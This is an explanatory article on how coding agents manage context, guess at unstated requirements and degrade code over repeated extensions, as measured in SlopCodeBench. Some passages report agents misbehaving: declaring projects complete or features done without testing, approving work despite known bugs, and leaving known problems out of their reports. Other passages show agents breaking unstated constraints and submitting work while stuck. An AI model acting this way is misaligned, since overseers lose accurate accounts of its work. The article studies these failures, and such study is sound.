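| Dropping the oldest turns | 40.3 | 1.21 million | 38.0% |
| Summarising | 53.5 | 1.04 million | 39.5% |
| CORVUS | 27.9 | 0.80 million | 40.1% |
| CORVUS and summarising | 29.6 | 0.64 million | 36.7% |

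With 382 tasks, differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance. The methods clearly save tokens, but these results are not good evidence that they make the agent more reliable. Summarising also increased the number of model calls, perhaps because the agent had to look up what the summary left out.

CORVUS may save less money than the paper reports. The paper's cost figures work out to $3 per million tokens for all input, with no discount for caching. A normal conversation can take most of its input from the cache, but CORVUS puts the file contents after a history that grows with every step, so the provider would have to process them as new input each time.

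Compaction goes further by summarising the whole conversation. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. Anthropic recommends adjusting the prompt until the summary captures everything relevant, and only then cutting what is superfluous. A summary can lose details, but it can also preserve a mistake. If the agent wrongly concluded that vouchers never apply to refunds, the summary may include this as a fact without the evidence needed to check it.

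One answer is to keep the original messages. In *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), the harness stores every message and gives each summary identifiers that lead back to the full text. Their agent beat Claude Code at every length from 32,000 to 1 million tokens on a test of reasoning over long inputs, although Ehrlich and Blackman developed the product they were testing. They acknowledge that an agent may still not look up the original when it should. Plain text search through the old conversation is also limited, because the agent has to know which words to search for.

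A notes file survives both compaction and the end of a session. The agent regularly writes down its progress and rereads the file later. In Anthropic's example, a version of Claude playing Pokémon used notes to keep count over more than a thousand game steps. Anything the agent doesn't write down is lost. A wrong note can do more lasting harm than a wrong sentence in a conversation, because every later session starts from it.

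According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, so the main agent never sees what the subagent read. Splitting a 100-step task evenly among ten subagents doesn't by itself make the task more likely to succeed. At 99% reliability per step, the chance that all ten subagents succeed is still only 37%. Splitting the task helps if each subagent works more reliably in its smaller context, or if something checks each result before the next part begins.

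Starting a fresh session removes the most context. In the method from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), a first agent divides the specification into a list of tasks. In later sessions, agents implement one feature at a time and leave files describing the state of the work for the next session. According to a summary of the article, this method was a response to several failures. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the code half finished. Agents in later sessions found a partly built program and declared the project complete. They also marked features as done without testing them end to end.

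A fresh session depends entirely on what the previous one left behind, and preparing and reading the handover takes time and tokens. But an engineer at Anthropic found fresh sessions essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as the context approached its apparent limit, even with compaction. With Claude Opus 4.5 the problem largely disappeared, and the engineer went back to one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of a harness rule that became outdated when the model improved. A team's rule about session length therefore needs retesting when the team changes models.

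### How agents complete long tasks anyway

If Mittal's average of 0.61 applied to coding agents, they would almost never finish even ordinary tasks. The larger Nemotron model took a median of at least 70 turns on *SWE-Bench* tasks, and 0.61 to the 70th power is about one in a quadrillion.

The research organisation METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

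METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

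These horizons measure time rather than steps, but METR's data also conflict with the idea that every step carries a small, independent risk of failure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have six identical results. An agent's success evidently depends a lot on the particular task, not just on its length.

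The curve that METR (2026) fits to its results also falls more slowly than Mittal's. One can write it as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success declines. With a *β* of 1, a model would complete about 9% of tasks ten times as long as its horizon. With a constant risk per minute, it would complete 0.1%. Even METR's curve is too simple, according to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks, difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones.

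One reason agents can get through many steps is that they can notice and repair mistakes. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of wrong steps and the agent repairs all of those. The effective reliability per step becomes

$$r' = 1 - (1 - r)(1 - c)$$

If *r* is 0.99 and the check catches 90% of mistakes, *r'* is 0.999. The chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90% with the same model. The agent's second change in the basket example was a repair of this kind. Mittal's runs had no comparable check, and the agents rarely recovered from an error. Mittal therefore recommends checking individual steps wherever possible.

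METR's tasks suit this way of working because they are well specified and a program can score the results. Real work is often less clearly specified and harder to score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The human completion times behind METR's figures are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in these times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly affect the horizons' growth rate.

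Where no automatic test exists, a second agent can do some of the checking. The Anthropic engineer asked for a program for making simple video games. A single agent built one that looked finished, but characters in the games didn't respond to the controls. A harness with separate agents for planning, building and testing built a version whose games worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The testing agent clicked through the program as a user would, and had 27 criteria to check for one stage of the work. Early versions of this agent found real bugs and then approved the work anyway, so the engineer revised its instructions several times. This was a single comparison, and the engineer who built the harness also judged the results.

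A check also has to cover the mistake the agent made. The web shop's tests could not catch the broken German checkout no matter how often the agent ran them. The voucher test the agent wrote can only confirm the amount the agent chose.

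## Incomplete specifications: how agents settle decisions nobody made

Nobody at the shop had decided what the refund should be, so the voucher test had no right answer to check against. Even ordinary requests leave decisions like this open.

### Ten decisions in one sentence

Suppose a programmer at the shop types "add CSV export to the orders page". CSV is a plain text format for tables that spreadsheet programs can open. To write the export, the agent has to settle at least ten things:

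| Decision | A likely default | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Time zone of the dates | UTC, as in the database | The shop's local time |
| Who may export | Anyone who can open the page | Accounting only |
| Row limit | None | 10,000, with a warning |
| Cancelled orders | Included | Left out |
| Which orders | All of them | Those matching the filter on screen |
| What a row is | One order | One item |
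| Columns | Every stored field | Only those on the page |
| Amounts | Whole cents, as stored | Euros with a decimal comma |
| Refunds | Ignored | A separate column |
| Separator | Comma | Semicolon, which German versions of Excel expect |

Most of these defaults do little damage. If the separator is wrong, the first person to open the file complains and the fix takes a few minutes.

The time zone, by contrast, can cause a tax error. When a customer in Berlin orders at 12:30 a.m. on 1 January, it is still 11:30 p.m. on 31 December in UTC. The export uses UTC, so it puts the order in the old year, and the accountant who adds up the column reports the revenue in the wrong tax period.

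The default for permissions does harm when combined with the default for columns. Warehouse staff can open the orders page because they need to know what to pack, so every temporary packer can now download the postal and email addresses of all the shop's customers. Neither mistake causes an error message.

If each guess matches what the team wants with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, all ten match with a probability of

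$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

If the team settles five of the decisions beforehand, the chance rises to 33%, and if it settles eight, to 64%. These numbers are illustrative, and real guesses aren't independent, since an agent that finds an older export in the repository may copy several correct choices from it at once. The formula also treats a wrong separator as if it were as bad as a leaked customer list, so it is a better argument for settling the decisions where a wrong guess would do harm than for settling all ten.

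### Why the agent doesn't stop

An agent writing the date column of an export has to pick a time zone if the column includes times. It could stop and ask which one to use, but the most likely continuation of a half-written export is the rest of the export, so the agent will probably pick one itself.

Training probably adds to this. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that the usual coding benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the result. An agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that asked. They also criticise training for rewarding finished tasks without penalising an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

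They also tested whether a different reward would change the model's tendency to guess. They trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks with gaps in their specifications. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new tasks, it asked better questions and solved more of the tasks. A version trained only on database queries also improved on software tasks. The tendency to guess therefore comes at least partly from training.

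A guess is hard to recognise once the code exists. A reviewer normally reads a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes. The line `order.created_at.isoformat()` looks the same whether the accountant asked for UTC or the model wrote the most common way to print a date. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) likewise notes that the developer's assumptions are hard to tell from the agent's in finished code.

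Human programmers fill gaps too, often by asking someone across the room. According to Colthorp's *Agentic Engineering for Teams*, a guide from the software consultancy Atomic Object, this used to be good enough because the answer stayed in the head of the person who wrote the code. With agents, the answer stays in one developer's session while the rest of the team and its agents build other parts in parallel.

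### Removing details from complete instructions

Researchers usually measure the effect of missing information by removing it from a complete task. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, used 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a vaguer summary. Agents then worked from the full text, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full text and answered questions.

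All six models did worse with the summary than with the full text, but recovered part of the loss by asking questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-text score this way, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. However, the prompt in this experiment forced the agents to ask, and the simulated user knew which files needed changing, which a real customer wouldn't.

A second experiment tested whether models notice missing information. Each agent received either the full text or the summary. With a neutral prompt that allowed questions if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44% of the cases with a summary and asked needlessly in 8% of those with the full text. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts, although it programmed about as well as Sonnet 4.

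Asking good questions was a separate skill. Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions and got almost as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with 6.0, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know.

Sometimes not asking is fine, because the model guesses correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for formatting requirements but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. So an agent would probably guess that the CSV file needs a header row, but might well fail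 to guess how to handle a cancelled order that the shop has partly refunded.

Correct guesses were also less stable. When Yang and colleagues switched to another version of the same model, compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A team that relies on its agent's good defaults may lose some of them when the model is updated. The study used older models and single prompts rather than agents, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

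### Do current agents notice and ask?

Models differ widely in how often they ask. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks in three benchmarks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 used the tool in 81% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% and gained nothing from the tool. A low rate of asking isn't necessarily a fault, because agents could reliably infer what was missing in 35 of the 100 programming tasks.

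Trinh and colleagues excluded such cases. Their 300 tasks contain 1,131 gaps, and reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. They report two numbers about questions. Recall is the share of gaps about which the agent asked a relevant question, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. On the software tasks, the results were:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when able to ask | Recall | Precision |
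|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The scores in the second column are very low in large part because a task has almost four gaps on average and the agent must resolve all of them. An agent with a 35% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four only 1.5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the export example. Recall is a better measure of the models, and none of them asked about even half the gaps.

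A model with low recall may still have noticed a problem. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures on these tasks, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models mostly showed no sign of noticing.

The kind of detail missing from an instruction also affects whether an agent asks for clarification. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how far a mistake would spread. Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the configuration.

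Agents asked clarifying questions more often as the target became vaguer, presumably because "which branch?" is an easy question to ask, but not steadily more often as the intended action became vaguer. They acted about as often on shared production systems as on contained ones (64.0% against 65.5%). The same Codex model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode. The models were mostly small, and the tests ran with all confirmation prompts switched off.

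Unstated limits on what the agent may do are the hardest gaps to see from outside. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, 20,160 runs in all. Part of their results:

| What the instructions left out | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
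| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, agents usually left the work unfinished, which a team would notice. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as before but broke nearly all the constraints. The zero overstates how reckless the agents were, because the tasks included tools that made violations tempting and the scoring counted violations of rules the agents had never seen. But a team that checks only whether the job is done couldn't tell the first row from the last. The packers' access to customer data is a gap of this kind.

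The newest models do much better when someone tells them to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents built 100 programs based on real jobs worth at least $4,000 each on the freelance platform Upwork. Every agent first questioned a simulated client and then worked alone. In a separate run, it answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, and 67% of its programs passed all the tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and 63%. Models that understood the requirements better also built more working programs, though a generally stronger model would do better at both.

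### Reviewing a plan and asking questions

A guess is easiest to correct before the agent has built anything on it. Many teams therefore have the agent read the code without changing it and write a plan, which a person corrects before the work starts. Changing "UTC" to "local time" in a plan takes seconds. *Your SDLC is your context engineering* (Kravets, 2026), an account from the startup Vendict, traces most of the company's critical issues to planning rather than code. That is one team's own judgement, but it fits the experiments.

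A plan helps only if it shows the decisions. "Add an export function and a button" is accurate but hides all ten choices. A better plan lists each choice with the agent's proposed answer and at least one alternative, so the reviewer can check the list instead of trying to think of what is missing.

Questions do the same job but interrupt someone. If constant questions take up the time that the agent saves, the team gains nothing. As Pu and colleagues put it, an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of the interruption. In a simple form, asking is worthwhile if

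$$p \cdot L > c$$

where *p* is the probability that the guess is wrong, *L* is what a wrong guess costs and *c* is the cost of asking. With a 20% chance of error and five minutes per question, a question pays for itself if the mistake would cost more than 25 minutes. The time zone and the permissions easily pass this test, and the separator doesn't.

A team can change how many questions an agent asks with one sentence in the prompt. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive. The model asked 266 questions of the waiting user and 124 of the busy one. Its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one, so the 142 extra questions raised the score less than the first 124 did.

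Asking everything at the start doesn't work either, because many decisions only become visible during building. For example, an agent may not think to ask how to export a partly refunded order until it discovers that the database allows partial refunds. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of database tasks but no access to the database, so that it could base its questions only on the instructions, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

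The problem seems milder in real client conversations. In the Upwork conversations where requirements came up later, Li and colleagues found that, on average, 69.2% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the exchange. An early round of questions can therefore catch many of them, but the agent still needs a way to ask again.

Another option is to postpone the decision. In *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), agents specify only what they know about a system and leave anything they would have to guess until later work needs it. This suits features such as refunds in the export, but it suits structural choices less well because an early choice can make later requirements harder to meet, as the benchmark SlopCodeBench shows.

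### Assumption lists and decision records

Some guesses will get through anyway. A team can require the agent to end each change with a list of its assumptions, such as "Dates are in UTC because the database stores them that way." A reviewer can then reject an assumption without searching the diff for it.

The list relies on the agent's account of its own work, which may be unreliable. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares agents' reports with the full record of what the agents did. In one example, a reader could not have learned from the report that the new code produces a server error when a user changes a password and then opens the site on another device. The old code logged the user out instead.

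*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using agents to verify an operating system kernel. The team found it infeasible to review all the assumptions the agents made, and sometimes discovered that an agent had known of a substantial problem but hadn't mentioned it until asked. They got better results by having a fresh agent explain the state of the project, its problems and its plan, which often revealed hidden assumptions.

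It is unclear whether telling agents to disclose their assumptions solves the problem. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study, proposes a test with external libraries, which a program can count. The researchers will compare the number of new libraries an agent names with the number it uses, and they expect the first number to be lower even when the instructions demand a full list. Assumptions about time zones and permissions are harder to count, so an agent's list of them is probably even less complete.

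Once a team has accepted or corrected an assumption, it needs to record the decision outside the session. Many teams use decision records, short files in the repository that give a decision, its reason and its date. For the export, one might read: "Exports use the shop's local time, because accounting closes its books by local day. Decided by finance, 3 November." The name of the person or department matters because it shows the next agent or programmer that this was a choice, which the voucher function and its test can't show. Atomic Object's teams keep such decisions in the repository, where agents can read them, and OpenAI keeps versioned plans there too.

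The agent needs these records in its context, where they take up space. Five hundred records of 100 tokens each would fill a quarter of a 200,000-token window. Stating more requirements in the prompt can also reduce accuracy on them, by as much as 19% in Yang and colleagues' tests. Grabowski proposes giving the agent one file of project-wide decisions for every task, plus only the specifications for the part being changed and its direct dependencies.

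### Spec Kit, Kiro and their critics

Specification-driven tools combine these habits into a fixed procedure. GitHub's Spec Kit, as Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, describe it, has four stages:

1. Specify: the agent and the developer write down what the software should do.
2. Plan: the agent works out how to build it.
3. Tasks: the agent divides the plan into small pieces of work.
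4. Implement: the agent writes the code.

Amazon's Kiro similarly produces three files, for requirements, design and tasks. The developer can correct each document before the next stage starts.

The tools spread quickly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public repositories, nearly all of them from 2025 or later. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools. The interviewees used specifications mainly for new features. They said agents became more reliable, but they also spent more time on planning and review. These are impressions, and the study didn't measure whether the software was more often what people wanted.

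Experiments offer little evidence on whether specifications are better than a short plan. Taghavi and Bhavani extended Spec Kit's procedure with steps that check each document against the repository, and tested them in 128 runs. A language model rated the results 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale than those of the original procedure. Both versions used specifications, so the experiment didn't compare specifications with a short plan.

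Birgitta Böckeler of Thoughtworks tried Kiro, Spec Kit and a third tool, Tessl, in 2025 and was sceptical. Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive documents that she would rather have reviewed the code, and the agent still didn't follow all of them. An agent can draft a specification in minutes, but a person still has to read it, and Böckeler objected to the reading. The selective use that Agarwal and colleagues found suggests that many users have reached a similar conclusion about small changes.

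An agent that drafts a specification quickly can still settle decisions nobody made. If it writes "dates are in UTC", it has made that choice just as it would have in code, and the sentence now looks like a requirement. The developer can read the choice more easily and object to it earlier, but only if they notice it among the other lines, and the templates don't point it out. *EPIC* therefore adds 40 practices for finding gaps, on the principle that a request for a "fast" query should state how fast, under what load and how someone will check.

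Long specifications also become outdated. Agarwal and colleagues found that many contain implementation details, which may help the agent but become wrong when the code changes. Colthorp's answer is to update the specification whenever implementation contradicts it. This keeps the specification and the code in agreement, but it can turn an agent's guess into the official rule if nobody checks which was right.

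Grabowski proposes automatically enforcing agreement between the specification and the code. The agent would update both together, and a program would reject the change if, for example, one part of the software used another without declaring it. A person would have to approve changes that break what one part guarantees to the others. Because the program compares structure, it wouldn't detect an export that prints UTC where the specification requires local time. If no test covered that requirement, the program would only issue a warning. Once someone had decided which year an order placed at half past midnight on 1 January belongs to, a test using that order would catch the mistake.

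## SlopCodeBench: agents that keep extending their own code

A test can catch a wrong date in the shop's export, but it doesn't measure how hard the export will be to change next month. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies this by having agents write programs and then extend them several times. An agent starts with an empty folder and a specification. When it finishes, it receives a new specification with more requirements and has to build on its own code. Each stage is called a checkpoint. "Slop" is slang for low-quality code that models produce in large amounts.

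The May 2026 version has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, and the researchers tested 15 models on it. A version from March had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints.

The specifications describe only what a program should accept and produce. Agents choose the internal structure themselves and never see the tests that grade them. Some related benchmarks give the agent a clean reference solution before each new stage, so it never has to build on its own earlier shortcuts.

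### Five requests for one search program

In the problem `code_search`, the agent builds a program that reads a folder of source files and a list of rules, and prints every piece of code that matches a rule. Suppose the agent takes a shortcut at checkpoint 1 and writes a loop over files ending in `.py` straight into the main function:

| Checkpoint | New requirement | Effect of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
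| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or simple text patterns | None. The program passes every test |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too, with some rules limited to certain languages | The agent has to move the file search out of the main function and keep track of each file's language |
| 3 | Patterns with placeholders, so that `print($X)` finds every call to `print` | Comparing text is no longer enough, and the program has to analyse the grammar of three languages |
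| 4 | Rules that select code by its syntax, and automatic fixes | Code written to print matches now also has to change files and handle fixes that overlap |
| 5 | Go, Rust and Java | Every place that treats languages separately needs three more cases |

The shortcut is reasonable at checkpoint 1, when nobody has mentioned other languages. An agent that instead puts all Python-specific code behind a common interface does slightly more work at the start, but can later add most of a new language in one place. In one finished program, nearly all the decisions ended up in a single 117-line function, which checked the type of rule and then branched again for each type.

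In the March version, all seven setups compared on this problem passed every test at the first two checkpoints, although only some had written extensible code. Their results diverged at checkpoint 3, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests, while GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Spark each passed 23. By checkpoint 5, the number of tests each of these two failed had grown from 21 to 40. Early design may explain the gap, but the two models may also have been worse at the harder task of analysing grammar.

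### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of quality that a program can calculate after every checkpoint. The first, structural erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. This is roughly the number of branches plus one. They give each function *f* a complexity mass:

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

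where CC is the cyclomatic complexity and SLOC the number of lines of source code. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\ \text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a program has one 100-line function of complexity 25 and ten 16-line helper functions, each of complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 25 × √100 = 250. Each helper has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, for a total of 160. Only the large function is above the cutoff, so erosion is 250/410, or 0.61.

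Now the agent adds a five-line branch to the large function. Its complexity rises to 26 and its length to 105 lines, so its mass is about 266 and erosion is 0.62. One branch has little effect on erosion, but ten such branches bring the function to a complexity of 35 and a length of 150 lines, and erosion to 0.73.

The cutoff can also make the measure jump. A function of complexity 10 adds nothing to the numerator, but with one more branch it adds its entire mass.

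Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

The tool AST-Grep flags wasteful lines by matching particular code structures. One rule catches code that copies data by converting it to JSON text and immediately back. If a program of 1,000 lines has 280 flagged lines and 80 duplicated ones, and 30 lines are both, its verbosity is 0.33.

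### Results from May 2026

No model solved any problem from beginning to end. Under the strictest criterion, a program solves a checkpoint only if it passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one. The best model solved 14.8% of the checkpoints, which is the figure for GPT-5.5 on Snorkel AI's current leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*. GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints were excluded, and 66.8% when only the core tests counted. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or demonstrates, so the programs usually did the main job but failed on details such as error handling.

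The failure to complete any of the 36 problems doesn't require the agent's code to get worse over time. If an agent solves each checkpoint with a probability of 28%, independently of the others, it completes a problem with five checkpoints only about 0.2% of the time, so it would probably complete none of the 36.

The quality measures are better evidence of decline. Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (a trajectory is one agent's path through one problem) and verbosity in 75.5%. In Claude Opus 4.7's solution to the problem `forge`, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the end, the agent had replaced this with a hand-written loop that handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches, without a shared helper function.

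Programs normally grow somewhat more complex as they gain features, so Orlanski and colleagues also measured code maintained by people. They used 48 human repositories in the March version of the paper and 473 in the May version. In the March version, erosion averaged 0.31 in the human repositories and 0.68 in the agents' programs, and verbosity averaged 0.15 and 0.33. Erosion rose in 55% of the 20 human repositories they tracked over time, compared with 79% of agent trajectories.

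The researchers point out that the human repositories weren't solutions to the same problems. They were also mostly established projects, in which one change is small compared with the existing code. An agent that has just started a program may double the program's size in one checkpoint. A fairer comparison would have human programmers start from the same specifications and make the same changes.

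### Fresh sessions, old code

Every checkpoint starts a fresh session. The agent gets the new specification and the program's folder, but no earlier conversation, command history or installed packages. A long conversation carried over between checkpoints therefore can't explain the decline across them. The agent's earlier decisions are still in the code it has to extend, so a team that restarts its agent every morning would have the same problem.

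Context rot may still contribute within a checkpoint, since the agent has more to read as the program grows. In the March version, the average checkpoint cost 2.9 times as much at the end of a problem as at the beginning, which suggests that the later sessions were longer.

The decline is likely due in part to agents adding to existing code without reorganising it. In *agent copy pasta*, an earlier post on the benchmark, Orlanski calls them "exceptionally lazy" in this respect. Adding another branch is often the quickest way to meet the current specification, and the task doesn't reward agents for making the next one easier to meet.

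Imitation may add to this. Dex Horthy, who runs the developer tools company HumanLayer, argues in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (September 2026) that agents copy the patterns they find in a repository, so one poor decision leads to more like it. This would resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in models without reasoning, but nobody has isolated such an effect in SlopCodeBench.

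Training may also make models wordy. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, cites research in which training on human preferences raised a model's scores largely by making its answers longer. That research was about answers in general, so this is only a plausible explanation for long code.

Showing that poor structure causes later failures is harder, because the later requirements may simply be more difficult. EvoClaw, another 2026 benchmark, offers a better comparison. According to Orlanski and colleagues, agents passed 80% of its stages in isolation, but only 38% when continuing from their own earlier work. Some of that difference could come from bugs the agents carried forward rather than from bad structure.

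### Prompts and repeated feedback

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts meant to produce better code. One forbade wordy code, excessive error checks and unnecessary abstractions. The other told the agent to plan before writing. Both lowered initial erosion and verbosity, but quality then declined at the same rate as without them. For example, if erosion normally starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 per checkpoint, a prompt that lowers the start to 0.4 delays any given level of erosion by two checkpoints.

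In the March version, the first prompt cut GPT-5.4's initial verbosity by about a third but raised its costs by 48%. Pass rates didn't improve consistently. Asking for clean code in an instruction file may therefore be worthwhile, but it is unlikely to keep a codebase clean.

Feedback during the work has a much larger effect. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. After every turn in which the agent changed code, the harness measured the changed functions. It then added a short report to the context that listed those with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them. A control group received the same general instructions after each change, but no measurements.

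Final erosion ranged from 0.046 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.696 for GPT-6 Luna with the control message, but fell almost to zero for all four models with the reports. Average erosion with the reports stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so the rise in erosion isn't inevitable. The control message alone also helped, and it accounted for most of Haiku's improvement.

The agents achieved much of this by splitting functions. In the worked example above, an agent could split the large function into five functions of 20 lines, each with a complexity of 5 or 6. The program would still contain the same 24 branches, but erosion would fall from 0.61 to zero. Chapados and colleagues tested for this by moving helper functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained. However, total branching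 in those models' programs also fell by 14% to 21%, so some of the simplification was real.

The reports had no detectable effect on correctness for any of the four models. When agents also received reports on code that their own tests didn't run, the average share of hidden tests they passed changed by -1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -3.6 to +0.1. A second analysis found a small loss. When agents received only the reports on untested code, erosion got worse in three models, so a team that measures only test coverage may get more complicated code.

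A complexity limit is easy to check, and agents clearly respond to it. But an agent can satisfy the limit by splitting a function at arbitrary places, so it works best as a reason to look at the function. OpenAI's routine for having agents clean up a repository is another way to apply pressure repeatedly.

### Newer models

Newer models have improved little under the strict criterion. These are some of the results on Snorkel AI's leaderboard as of 21 November 2026:

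| Model and effort setting | Strict | Without earlier tests | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.559 | 0.158 | $3.87 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.658 | 0.376 | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.700 | 0.347 | $0.99 |
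| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.467 | 0.240 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.495 | 0.240 | $4.17 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.5 by only three checkpoints out of 196, but its code is much less verbose, close to the March average for human repositories. The leaderboard didn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

At a higher effort setting, Opus 5.5 wrote cleaner code but cost four times as much and solved slightly fewer checkpoints. Small differences in the table mean little, because even the leaderboard's three GPT-5.4 entries with the same effort setting and harness version range in erosion from 0.280 to 0.509, possibly because the runs used different prompts.

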